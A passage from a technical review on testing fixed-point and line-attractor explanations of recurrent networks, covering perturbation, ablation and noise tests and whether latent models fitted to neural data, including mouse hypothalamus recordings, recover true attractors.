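| Unstable | 1.2 | 0.062 | 0.38 | the state leaves, and the sign of the push decides where it goes |

A good test of a line-attractor explanation is to push the state in a direction that has a component along the line but is perpendicular to the selection vector. If the explanation is right, the push should have no lasting effect, even though the initial displacement alone would suggest one.

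A line attractor explanation can also be tested on ordinary inputs. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* predicts that, without informative words, the state will quickly converge to the nearest fixed point and then hardly move.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) automates the test for networks with several attractors and saddles. It starts the network 100 times a small distance from each fixed point and records which fixed point the state reaches next. The results form a graph whose arrows give the probability of moving from one fixed point to another. An analyst can compare these arrows with the transitions the network makes during its task.

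### The flip-flop pulse test

In Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network, increasing the amplitude of an input pulse brings the state closer to a saddle, until the state crosses to another memory. They showed this for one of the network's 24 transitions, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), by raising the amplitude from 0 to 1.

Part of this result was inevitable, because the outcome has to change at some amplitude and a state exactly on the boundary between two basins cannot reach either attractor. The result is still informative because the state approached the saddle the search had found, rather than a saddle or cycle the search had missed.

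The saddle's repelling eigenvalue λ also predicts how long the state should linger near the saddle. If a pulse exceeds the switching threshold by a small amount ε, the state lands at a distance proportional to ε beyond the boundary, and this distance is multiplied by λ at each step. Making ε ten times smaller should therefore add ln 10/ln λ steps. In the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t)), λ is 2 at the repelling point, so the delay should grow by about 3.3 steps. Pulses that exceed the threshold by 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 take the state past 0.5 after 6, 10 and 13 further steps, which are increases of 4 and 3 steps, consistent with the prediction.

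### Transplanting a state

An analyst can also copy a state from one run into another. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) did this with recurrent networks that control an agent. Runs most often took about 250 steps to converge from a cold start. Starting from the state of a converged run reduced this to about 50.

The study then used canonical correlation analysis, a method that finds strongly correlated directions in two sets of data, to split the state into two parts. Runs still took about 50 steps when it kept only the top directions and randomized the rest, but took about 250 again when it randomized the top directions and kept the rest. The top directions are therefore sufficient and necessary for the faster convergence. The experiment shows where the network holds the information, but not whether a fixed point preserves it there.

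### Adding noise to the weights

Sussillo and Barak tested whether the sheet of slow points in their moving-average network relied on finely tuned weights. They added noise to the recurrent weights, with standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1. At each noise level, they ran 50 noisy copies of the network on 1,000 examples each.

With a standard deviation of 0.006, the mean squared error of the output was still below 0.01 on average. This was much higher than the original network's error of about 10⁻⁷, but a network that always output zero would have an error of about 0.17. The main fault was a drift in the output.

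In a copy with this much noise, the search again found a sheet of slow points in roughly the same place. The network's state now moved faster at every point on the sheet, and there was a new fixed point away from it. The eigenvalues help explain why the memory survived. If the slow modes are nearly normal, noise of 0.006 typically shifts their eigenvalues by no more than about 0.006. Over 30 seconds, the longest gap between pulses, such a shift changes a deviation along a slow mode by at most about 20%.

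The test shows that the sheet is robust, and the drift is consistent with a faster sheet. The test is weaker evidence that the task depends on the sheet, because the noise changed every weight. A stronger test would compare the 50 copies at one noise level and check whether those with the fastest sheets make the largest errors.

Targeted changes are more informative. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studies a network whose state jumps between two clusters, and attributes the jumps to "kick neurons" that other neurons drive with accumulated noise. Suppressing either the kick neurons or their noise drive stopped the jumps. Strengthening them made the state overshoot the opposite cluster, and control changes to other neurons left the jumps intact. Every comparison used the same starting states and input noise. Suppression also removed the eigenvalue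 pairs that the study classifies as critical, so it changed the local dynamics as well as the behaviour.

### Removing parts of the weight matrix

Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, asked how much of its weight matrix a network needs. They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units on context-dependent integration and another 20 to generate sine waves. They first rebuilt the weight matrix from its largest singular values and the corresponding patterns. They counted performance as preserved if the error was at most four times the original, which required 88 of the 100 patterns in one example network and 86 in another.

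Adding patterns did not steadily improve performance. One network worked on a set of trials when it had 60 patterns, but with 61 it made the wrong choice on half of the trials. Short simulations from the original network's slow points showed that the 61st pattern had changed the local dynamics mainly in the region where trials begin, and this small change sent the state toward the wrong endpoint. A large loss of performance is therefore poor evidence about what the altered part of a network normally does.

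Krause and colleagues instead measured the effect of each removal on the local dynamics. To remove a direction a of unit length from the output side of the weight matrix W, they computed:

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

They then compared the next state with and without the removal, at more than 100 states along the network's average paths. An operative dimension is a direction whose removal changes the next state a lot. If h is the vector of unit activities, removing a direction a changes the next state in proportion to |aᵀWh|, which is largest when a points along Wh, the input that the units receive from one another. The operative dimensions on the output side are therefore the main directions of this recurrent input along the average paths.

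The table gives the number of dimensions that preserved performance. The input-side dimensions are patterns of activity to which the weights respond.

| Task | Largest singular values, example network | Operative, output side | Operative, input side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The reduced networks reproduced both the original output and the original paths through state space. As a control, Krause and colleagues chose dimensions by sampling random states instead of states the network visited, and the resulting networks performed much worse.

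They also computed separate dimensions for each context and each choice. Networks built from one context's dimensions performed poorly in the other context, while networks built from one choice's dimensions performed fairly well on trials with the other choice. This fits the explanation by Mante and colleagues, in which each context has its own line attractor and both choices lie along it.

The main limitation of operative dimensions is that they preserve the motion along sampled paths regardless of its cause. They show which weights are sufficient, but not whether the fixed points are necessary. To relate these weights to the fixed points, an analyst could search each reduced network for the original fixed points and check whether the task fails when they disappear.

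### How a network processes "not bad"

Another test is to build a simple model from the explanation and measure how much of the network's performance it recovers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did this in 2020 for the networks that classify reviews by counting positive and negative words along a line attractor. When they shuffled the words of Yelp reviews, a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, to a level close to that of a classifier that only counts words. The network therefore relied on word order, which the line attractor explanation left out.

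One study trained networks to keep a running total of word values in a small invented language. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. Ordinary words moved the network's state along a line attractor, but the two modifiers pushed it off the line, for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". While the state was off the line, the network responded differently to the next word.

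A fixed point cannot reveal this effect, because the change happens at a state h_mod that the network reaches just after reading the modifier. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore computed the input Jacobian K at h_mod and compared it with its value at a point h* on the line:

ΔK = K(h_mod) − K(h*)

The linearization was only with respect to the input and only for a single step, so it did not matter that the state was still moving. If w holds the output weights and x represents a word, then w·ΔKx is how much the modifier changes that word's effect on the output.

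In the GRU trained on Yelp, most of the 10,000 most common words hardly changed the input Jacobian, as measured by the size of ΔK. A few changed it a lot, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning". The cutoff for a large change was arbitrary, but the results did not depend much on it. For "the", w·ΔKx was close to zero with both positive and negative words. "Extremely" strengthened both kinds, and "not" pushed each kind toward the opposite sign.

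A plane at right angles to the line attractor accounts for 96.2% of the variance in the states that modifiers produce. Deviations in this plane fade with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. An analyst who plotted only the two directions in which the network's activity varies most would miss this plane.

### Removing the effect of modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then tested whether the network needs these directions. At every step, they removed the state's component in a three-dimensional modifier subspace. The network could no longer process "not" and "extremely", but it still added up ordinary words. Its accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect.

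Similar tests explained smaller effects of word position. The GRU's learned starting state lies off the line and acts like the word "extremely", so it gives extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing the state's component in the modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing its component in a random plane did not lower it. The last words of a review also count more, because each word has a temporary effect on the output that takes about 50 steps to fade. Adding 50 blank words to the end of each review let this effect fade and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points.

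### The rebuilt model

The next step was to describe how the input Jacobian varies with the state:

K(h_mod) ≈ K(h*) + Σₚ [mₚ·(h_mod − h*)]Aₚ

Each vector mₚ measures how far the state is from the line in one direction, and the matrix Aₚ describes how that distance changes the effect of every word. One such term captured 83% of the variation across modifiers, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%.

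This formula suggests a word-counting model in which the effect of a modifier fades over time. For example, suppose "good" normally adds 1, and "not" changes its value by −2, an effect that decays with a time constant of 4.3 words. Right after "not", "good" counts as −1. Three words later it counts as about 0, and ten words later as 0.8.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained several versions of this model on Yelp, with 400 modifiers. The last column shows how much of the GRU's advantage over plain word counting each version recovered.

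| Model | Test accuracy | Advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 93.57% | 0% |
| With effects of beginning and end | 94.37% | 35% |
| With modifiers that scale ordinary word values | 94.76% | 52% |
| With modifiers that have their own word values | 95.40% | 81% |
| With all of these effects | 95.63% | 91% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 100% |

The full model has about six times as many parameters as plain word counting, so some of its gain may come from greater flexibility. Flexibility can hardly explain the third row, where adding only 800 parameters recovered half of that gain.

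The test was less informative on IMDB film reviews. Word counting reached 89.47% and the GRU 89.63%, so there was almost no advantage to explain. The full model reached 90.75%, above the GRU but below an LSTM's 91.59%.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the rebuilt model to the reviews rather than to the GRU's answers, so the two may reach similar accuracy in different ways. Comparing their answers on individual reviews, especially those the GRU gets wrong, would be a stricter test. The removal experiments are better evidence of how the GRU works, while the rebuilt model shows that the proposed mechanism could account for most of the GRU's advantage.

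### Controls

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows which features come from the architecture. The Continuous Thought Machine, for instance, had only attracting fixed points even before training. *Learning low-dimensional dynamics from whole-brain data improves task capture* (2023) also compares the eigenvalues at a fixed point with their values before training, and stresses the importance of training with several random seeds.

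If networks trained from many seeds share a mechanism, it is probably not an accident of one training run. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. The networks consistently learned the familiar solutions, with line attractors for integration, a cube of attractors for the flip-flop, and a ring for remembering an angle.

Such agreement does not show that the task requires the mechanism. Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks and penalized them whenever a linear rule could predict a standard network's activity from theirs. The penalty excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, which any successful network must share. The new networks solved the same tasks in other ways. One flip-flop network had no stable fixed point at any of its eight memories. Its activity oscillated around unstable points, and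 its output was slightly less accurate. An explanation therefore needs evidence from the particular network it describes, even if every standard network trained on the task has the same fixed points.

To avoid fitting the explanation to a few examples, an analyst should choose the tolerance, the modes and any list of important inputs using one set of trials, then test the predictions on a held-out set. The held-out set should include inputs for which rival explanations give different predictions, such as reviews containing "not bad".

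### Longer trials and more noise

Two different mechanisms can produce similar outputs within a trial because training only penalizes errors made by the end of it. Suppose two networks each store a direction on a ring, and the stored direction drifts by at most 0.0002 radians per step. After 256 steps, neither network's error can exceed about 3 degrees. If the first network has eight evenly spaced attractors, its state eventually stops at one of them, and the error never exceeds 22.5 degrees. If the second has a limit cycle and drifts steadily at the maximum speed, its error after 10,000 steps is about 115 degrees. Ságodi and colleagues point out that the greatest long-run error is the distance to the next fixed point in the first case and 180 degrees in the second.

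Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, used longer delays to separate mechanisms in 1,524 networks trained on one task. Each network received two noisy signals that represented handwritten digits, with a delay after each, and had to report their sum. To classify the networks, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped the input at the end of the delay and ran each network for ten more trial lengths:

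- In 703 networks, the state stayed at a fixed point that stored the memory.
- In 534, it drifted to a fixed point that did not depend on the stimulus, so the memory was in the slow approach to that point.
- In 182, it approached a limit cycle.
- In 105, the result depended on the stimulus.

Ghazizadeh and Ching then extended the delay to as much as five times its usual length. Networks that stored memories at fixed points were unaffected. Those that relied on a slow approach kept their memories for up to twice the usual delay, then gradually lost them.

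Noise in the first stimulus gave the opposite ranking. It often pushed networks with several memory attractors into the wrong basin, where they stayed. Networks that relied on a slow approach had no competing attractors and were much more robust. Longer delays and added noise therefore check different predictions, and a good test uses both.

Qian and Pehlevan found similar differences. The network that stored an angle in rotating activity did worse than standard networks when the delay was a small part of the trial, but significantly better when the delay was a large part of the trial and noise was high.

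### A worked protocol

Suppose a tanh network of 100 units has to remember the sign of its latest input pulse for 50 steps. With zero input, the search finds two attractors and a saddle between them, with one repelling eigenvalue of 1.2. The proposed explanation is that each attractor stores one sign, and a pulse changes the memory by pushing the state past the saddle. An analyst can test it as follows:

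1. Write down the predictions and set aside new input sequences for testing.
2. Repeat the search in double precision with a stricter tolerance and different starting states. The same three points should appear. Two runs that start on opposite sides of the saddle, along its repelling direction, should end at different attractors.
3. Find the pulse amplitude that just switches the memory, then approach it from above. The state should linger near the saddle, and each tenfold reduction in the excess should add about 12.6 steps.
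4. When the state is close to the saddle, reverse the part of its deviation that lies along the repelling mode. The network should end with the opposite memory. Changes of the same size along attracting modes should not affect the outcome.
5. Extend the delay to 500 steps on the new sequences. Both memories should last.
6. Add noise to the weights of 50 copies and repeat the search and the long delay. Copies that lose an attractor should forget the corresponding sign, and copies that keep both should remember both.
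7. Repeat the analysis on untrained networks and on networks from ten training seeds, to learn whether the mechanism comes from training and how general it is.

If only step 5 fails, that would suggest that the network stores its memories at slow points rather than attractors. Step 3 would refute the proposed switching mechanism if, as the pulse approaches the threshold, the state lingers somewhere other than the saddle and then changes memory.

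## Do a fitted model's fixed points belong to the system behind the data?

Eisenmann and colleagues fitted a network to a cortical neuron's voltage. The network has a resting state and a spiking cycle, and it takes a smaller push to start the spiking than to stop it. The neuron may not share these properties, and experiments on the network alone cannot show whether it does.

A recurrent network trained to reproduce recorded activity is a fitted latent model. Its hidden state follows a learned update rule, and a readout turns the state into predicted activity. Training adjusts the update rule and the readout until the predictions match the recordings. Researchers then search the model for fixed points and present them as properties of the recorded system, often a brain circuit.

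### What a change of coordinates preserves

A hidden state has no natural axes or units. Many combinations of dynamics and readout describe the same system equally well, as Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*. The most that a fit can achieve is a model state z that corresponds to the true state h through a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, z = φ(h). With constant input, the model's update is then:

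G(z) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(z)))

If h* is a fixed point of F, then G(φ(h*)) = φ(F(h*)) = φ(h*), so φ(h*) is a fixed point of G. By the chain rule, the model's Jacobian there is PJP⁻¹, where J and P are the Jacobians of F and φ at h*. If Jv = λv, then PJP⁻¹ maps Pv to λPv, so the eigenvalue stays the same and the eigenvector changes from v to Pv.

For example, changing coordinates to z = eʰ in the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) moves the fixed points from −0.957, 0 and 0.957 to 0.384, 1 and 2.604. The slopes at these points are still 0.17, 2 and 0.17, but the repelling point is no longer halfway between the attractors. The value of q is the same at h = −0.5 and h = 0.5 in the original coordinates, but in the new ones it is about 12 times as large at the state h = 0.5 as at h = −0.5.

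| Property | Unchanged by new coordinates? |
|---|---|
| Number of fixed points | yes |
| Eigenvalues at a fixed point | yes |
| Which starting states lead to which attractor | yes |
| Whether a small input leaves a lasting trace | yes |
| Distances between points, or to a basin boundary | no |
| Angles between eigenvectors, and so transient growth | no |
| Value of q at a moving state | no |
| Eigenvalues at a moving state | no |

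The last row applies to slow points. At a moving state, the change of coordinates turns the Jacobian J into P₂JP₁⁻¹, where P₁ is evaluated at the current state and P₂ at the next one. At h = 0.5, the slope is 0.84 in the old coordinates and 1.09 in the new ones, so apparent decay becomes apparent growth. The difference is small if the state barely moves, because P₁ and P₂ are then almost equal.

The comparison between the pushes that start and stop the spiking depends on distances in the model's state space, so an equally good model could reverse the result. Expressing each push as an injected current would avoid this, because a current has the same meaning in the model and the neuron. Models with different time steps also need to be compared by their time constants in seconds, because doubling the step squares every eigenvalue but leaves the time constants unchanged.

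### Fixed points that the data do not constrain

A model can predict perfectly and still have fixed points that its source lacks. Suppose the source is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), with a single fixed point at 0. A model with two variables could be:

z₁(t+1) = 0.5z₁(t)

z₂(t+1) = tanh(2z₂(t))

If the readout uses only z₁, every prediction is correct. But the model has two attractors with a saddle between them, so an analyst might conclude that the source stores one bit.

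An injective readout rules out this case because it maps different states to different activity. It cannot rule out spurious fixed points in regions the recordings never reach, so fixed points far from the fitted activity deserve little weight.

Choosing the model with the best predictions can make the problem worse. Versteeg and colleagues simulated neurons driven by a system with three variables, then fitted models with linear readouts to the simulated activity. The models predicted best when they had more than three variables. In models with ten variables, about six had no effect on the predicted firing rates.

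Researchers can check for such variables without knowing the true system. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* measures how well a linear map can recover the model's state from its predicted firing rates. In 30 models of a simulated flip-flop network, with 3 to 64 variables each, this score was generally lower for larger models. It agreed closely with a score that used the network's true states.

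### A false long memory

Recordings usually cover only a small share of a circuit's neurons, and a model may attribute the influence of the others to the recorded ones. Suppose a hidden input a drives a recorded unit x:

a(t+1) = 0.99a(t) + noise

x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + a(t)

The unit itself loses 80% of its activity at each step. An analyst who records only x and fits x(t+1) = βx(t) by least squares will find, in a long recording:

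β = cov(x(t+1), x(t))/var(x) = 0.2 + cov(a, x)/var(x)

Let a have variance 1, and write c for the covariance of a and x and v for the variance of x. Both are constant in the steady state, so c = 0.99(0.2c + 1) and v = 0.04v + 0.4c + 1. The solutions are c ≈ 1.234 and v ≈ 1.556, which give β ≈ 0.993. The unit's own time constant is 0.6 steps, but the model's is about 149 steps.

The model explains about 99% of the variance in the next value, so its prediction accuracy doesn't reveal the error. The data do contain a slow decay, but it comes from the input. Pushing the unit directly would reveal the error, because only 0.03% of the push would remain after five steps, while the model predicts 97%. If x also receives its own noise with variance 1, β falls to about 0.68, which is still more than three times the true factor.

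### Spurious attractors in partly observed networks

In this example, some part of the system does have a slow mode. But Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) show in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that a fitted model can have a slow mode even when the full network has none.

One study simulated two linear networks that add up an input over time: a line attractor and a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity excites the next and no pattern sustains itself. It recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both appeared to be line attractors. In each model, the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest.

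A small model cannot contain a long chain. If its units forget quickly, it can produce a long memory only through a large eigenvalue. Qian and colleagues confirmed this in networks driven by noise:

τ dz/dt = −z + Bz + noise

In this equation, a mode of B with eigenvalue 1 never decays, while one with eigenvalue 0 decays as fast as a single neuron. For a very long recording and negligible regularization, the fitted matrix is:

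Â = B_rr + B_rh S_hr S_rr⁻¹

The subscripts r and h stand for recorded and hidden neurons, and S holds the covariances of their activity. The second term is the hidden neurons' influence, multiplied by the best linear estimate of their activity from the recorded neurons. It corresponds to cov(a, x)/var(x) in the example above.

If B is normal, the fit never overestimates the longest time constant, and it recovers a good line attractor even from a small sample of neurons. For a feedforward chain, every eigenvalue of B is 0, but as the chain grows while the number of recorded neurons stays the same, the largest eigenvalue of the fitted matrix approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

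Low-rank networks can produce the same error. With 5% of the neurons recorded, a rank-2 network without slow modes looked like a line attractor, and a rank-3 network looked like a plane attractor. For tanh networks, the fitted models also had limit cycles and stable fixed points that the original networks lacked. All four fitting methods that Qian and colleagues tried gave the wrong attractor structure, and adding hidden units to the fitted model did not correct it.

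Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) report more encouraging results in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*. They fitted rank-1 networks to a full-rank network that performs context-dependent decisions. With only 1% of the neurons, these fits reproduced the recorded paths well, whereas fits without a rank limit did worse. But this measures the match between paths, which was also excellent in the misleading fits of Qian and colleagues. Valente and colleagues provide stronger support with a separate test of the mechanism they had inferred, in which they silenced the same groups of neurons in the fitted and original networks.

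Knowing the wiring can also help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish whose connections were known. An unconstrained model replaced sensory input with false recurrent connections inside one population of neurons. After a strong push, it oscillated when the simulated fish did not. A second model was given a list of the connections that exist between two populations, but not their strengths. It recovered the sign and pattern of those strengths and responded correctly to the push.

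### Tests with known fixed points

The most direct check is to fit a model to a simulated system and compare their fixed points. Versteeg and colleagues did this for ODIN, a model with an approximately injective nonlinear readout. They simulated the Arneodo system, which is chaotic and has three variables and three fixed points. They then converted its state into the spikes of 12 simulated neurons, each with its own S-shaped response.

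They aligned the model's state with the true one to compare the positions of the fixed points, and they also compared the eigenvalues of the Jacobians. ODIN with three variables recovered both. A model with a linear readout found three points in roughly the right places but missed the rotation around the central one. The neurons' nonlinear responses had bent the three-dimensional activity into a shape that a linear readout from three variables cannot produce, so this model could not be the true system in different coordinates.

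Good prediction accompanied correct fixed points in this test, but the conditions were favourable: the number of variables was correct, the system had no external input, and the comparison used representative models. A more flexible readout without the injectivity constraint also did well with three variables, but its hidden states quickly became less accurate with more, and nobody knows the right number for a brain recording.

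*JEDI* tests its method on a network trained to remember a direction and later respond in that direction. A separate network generates the fitted model's recurrent weights for each trial and phase. The data had 2,880 trials, covering 36 directions with 20 variations in each of four phases. The fit explained 94% of the variance in activity. When plotted, the fitted model's fixed points resembled the original network's, with a central point and a ring, but the match was judged by eye.

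This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each trial has its own weights and the plotted ring could combine single fixed points from many fitted networks. Showing that the method recovers a ring attractor would require finding the whole ring under a single set of weights and comparing the eigenvalues along it. The same applies to *JEDI*'s analysis of monkey motor cortex, where the model had stable fixed points that clustered by reach direction.

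### When the model also infers the input

Experimenters rarely know all the inputs to a brain area, so many models infer them from the recorded activity. This creates a further ambiguity. Take any recorded series h(t) and any number λ. The equation

h(t+1) = λh(t) + u(t)

fits the series exactly if u(t) = h(t+1) − λh(t). Recurrent dynamics and input can therefore explain the same activity in any proportion, and only an assumption about the input can decide between them.

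The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* shows how this affects fixed points. It provides simulated recordings from networks that perform a 3-bit flip-flop task, a set of 15 cognitive tasks and a reaching task with a model arm. The paper fits several versions of LFADS to the flip-flop data, varying the penalty that keeps inferred inputs close to a sparse prior.

Two of the fitted models had hidden activity almost identical to the true activity. In one, the inferred inputs resembled the pulses that switch a memory, and the model reproduced the expected arrangement of attractors and saddles. In the other, the inferred inputs resembled the stored memories themselves. Because the input already carried the memories, this model did not need the attractors, and its fixed points were wrong. The comparison of fixed points was again visual, but the difference was clear.

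Increasing the penalty improved the inferred inputs until it became so strong that the model fitted the data poorly. The sparse prior suits a flip-flop, whose inputs are brief pulses, but it would be a bad assumption for a brain area that receives a slow, continuous signal. The benchmark cannot measure the accuracy of inferred inputs when the true ones are unknown.

### Residual dynamics

Repeated trials offer a way to separate recurrence from input. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, subtract the average activity for a task condition from each trial and analyze what remains. If the input is the same on every trial of the condition, it affects the average and drops out of the difference. A small residual δ then follows:

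δ(t+1) ≈ J(t)δ(t) + noise

Here J(t) is the recurrent Jacobian along the average path. The method acts like a perturbation experiment that uses natural variability as the perturbation, and it doesn't require a fixed point.

In the example of the false long memory, if the slow input takes the same course on every trial and the recorded unit has its own noise, the residuals decay by the correct factor of 0.2 per step. If the slow input differs from trial to trial, as it might with changes in arousal or attention, it remains in the residuals and can create the false memory again.

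Measurement noise causes the opposite error. If it makes up half the variance of the measured residuals, an ordinary regression halves the estimate, so a true factor of 0.9 appears as 0.45. Earlier measurements can correct this. For a single mode, let y be the measured residual, including noise that is independent at each step. Then:

cov(y(t+1), y(t−1))/cov(y(t), y(t−1)) = λ

The noise cancels because neither covariance is between a measurement and itself. Galgali and colleagues apply a version of this idea, known as an instrumental variable, to many neurons at once.

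They applied the method to prefrontal cortex in monkeys that judged a moving stimulus and answered with an eye movement. The recurrent dynamics changed during the trial but were always stable. During the eye movements, the average activity rotated strongly, but the residuals did not show matching recurrent dynamics. The rotation therefore probably came from input. A latent model fitted only to the average activity could easily have reproduced it with a spiral fixed point.

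### A line attractor in the hypothalamus

One of the best-tested biological cases comes from VMHvl, a part of the mouse hypothalamus where artificial stimulation can trigger attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) fitted switching linear models to recordings from six male mice during encounters with other males. Each model had seven or eight hidden variables and three or four linear regimes.

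In the regime where most attacks occurred, one variable had a time constant of more than 50 seconds, much longer than the others. It was low while a mouse sniffed the intruder, higher during dominance mounting and highest during attacks. It stayed high in the pauses between attacks and decayed over tens of seconds after the intruder left. When a second intruder arrived, the activity briefly left the line of slow points, then returned to nearly the same place. Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more time attacking (r² = 0.77).

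To test for a line attractor, Nair and colleagues computed the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. They counted any score above zero as evidence of a line attractor. This is a very weak criterion, because the score is above zero whenever the two time constants differ. Qian and colleagues give the threshold as 1, which requires the longest time constant to be at least twice the second longest. But their feedforward chain scored above 6, so even a high score is not specific to line attractors.

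A more informative comparison is with the medial preoptic area, a region involved in mating, where the same method found no dominant slow variable during either mating or aggression. So the method and the slow response of the calcium sensors do not produce a line attractor in every region.

The main rival explanation is that VMHvl receives a slow signal from elsewhere. Models fitted without measurements of the mice's positions had the same slow variable, but an unmeasured smell, hormone or input from another brain area could still be the source. Analyzing residual dynamics cannot distinguish the two explanations, because free encounters between mice do not repeat with the same input. Nair and colleagues wrote that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons.

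### Stimulating chosen neurons

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) performed this test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. The technique requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting, so their mice watched other mice fight. Fitting a switching model again gave one slow variable and one fast one. After the other mice had left, Vinograd and colleagues used light to stimulate five neurons at a time, chosen for their large weights on one of these variables.

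The researchers stimulated the slow variable's neurons in two-second pulses, 20 seconds apart, and the effects added up. Activity rose with each pulse and decayed too slowly to return to its starting level before the next. Pulses to the fast variable's neurons had only a brief effect. In another test, the researchers moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off. It returned to the point on the line where they had moved it, not to the original baseline. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that had little weight on either variable did not move the activity along either one.

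These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which the recorded neurons merely follow a slow external signal. If they did, their response to a direct pulse would fade quickly, as in the example with the factor of 0.2. Neurons that the light did not target also accumulated the pulses, and this held when the researchers excluded cells within 50 micrometres of a target. This suggests that a network holds the memory, not just the stimulated cells.

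In eight mice, the model's time constant also correlated strongly with a separate measurement of how much stimulating one slow-variable neuron activated the others (r² = 0.87). The rate at which activity rose during the observed fights did not correlate with this measurement (r² = 0.01), so Vinograd and colleagues suggest that outside input drives the rise. If so, the recurrent network would explain why the activity persists but not why it rises.

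*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar test in female mice. Briefly inhibiting the network pushed its activity off the line attractor, and the activity then returned to the nearest point on the line. A model predicted these returns after being fitted to data that excluded the stimulation periods and the 20 seconds following each one.

One remaining objection is that the line is leaky. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of a deviation remains after 20 seconds but only 5% after five minutes, so the line consists of slow points rather than true fixed points. With this leak, each pulse would add 82% as much as the one before. But the measured activity stopped accumulating after the third pulse, which Vinograd and colleagues interpret as reaching the end of the line.

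The mechanism is also uncertain. In simulations, fast excitatory connections could not produce the observed persistence, while chemical signals lasting about 20 seconds could. Much of the memory may therefore lie in slow chemical processes that the recordings do not measure. The pulses could also have activated a loop through other brain areas, so the experiment does not prove that VMHvl can hold the memory alone. Stimulation caused no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, so the experiment also did not show that moving along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

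Even the choice between a line attractor and a feedforward chain is unresolved, because a long chain can also add up pulses and hold the total for a while. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target neurons to tell the two apart. One clue would be the activity after a pulse, which should stay in a single, slowly fading pattern on a line attractor but pass through a sequence of different patterns in a chain.
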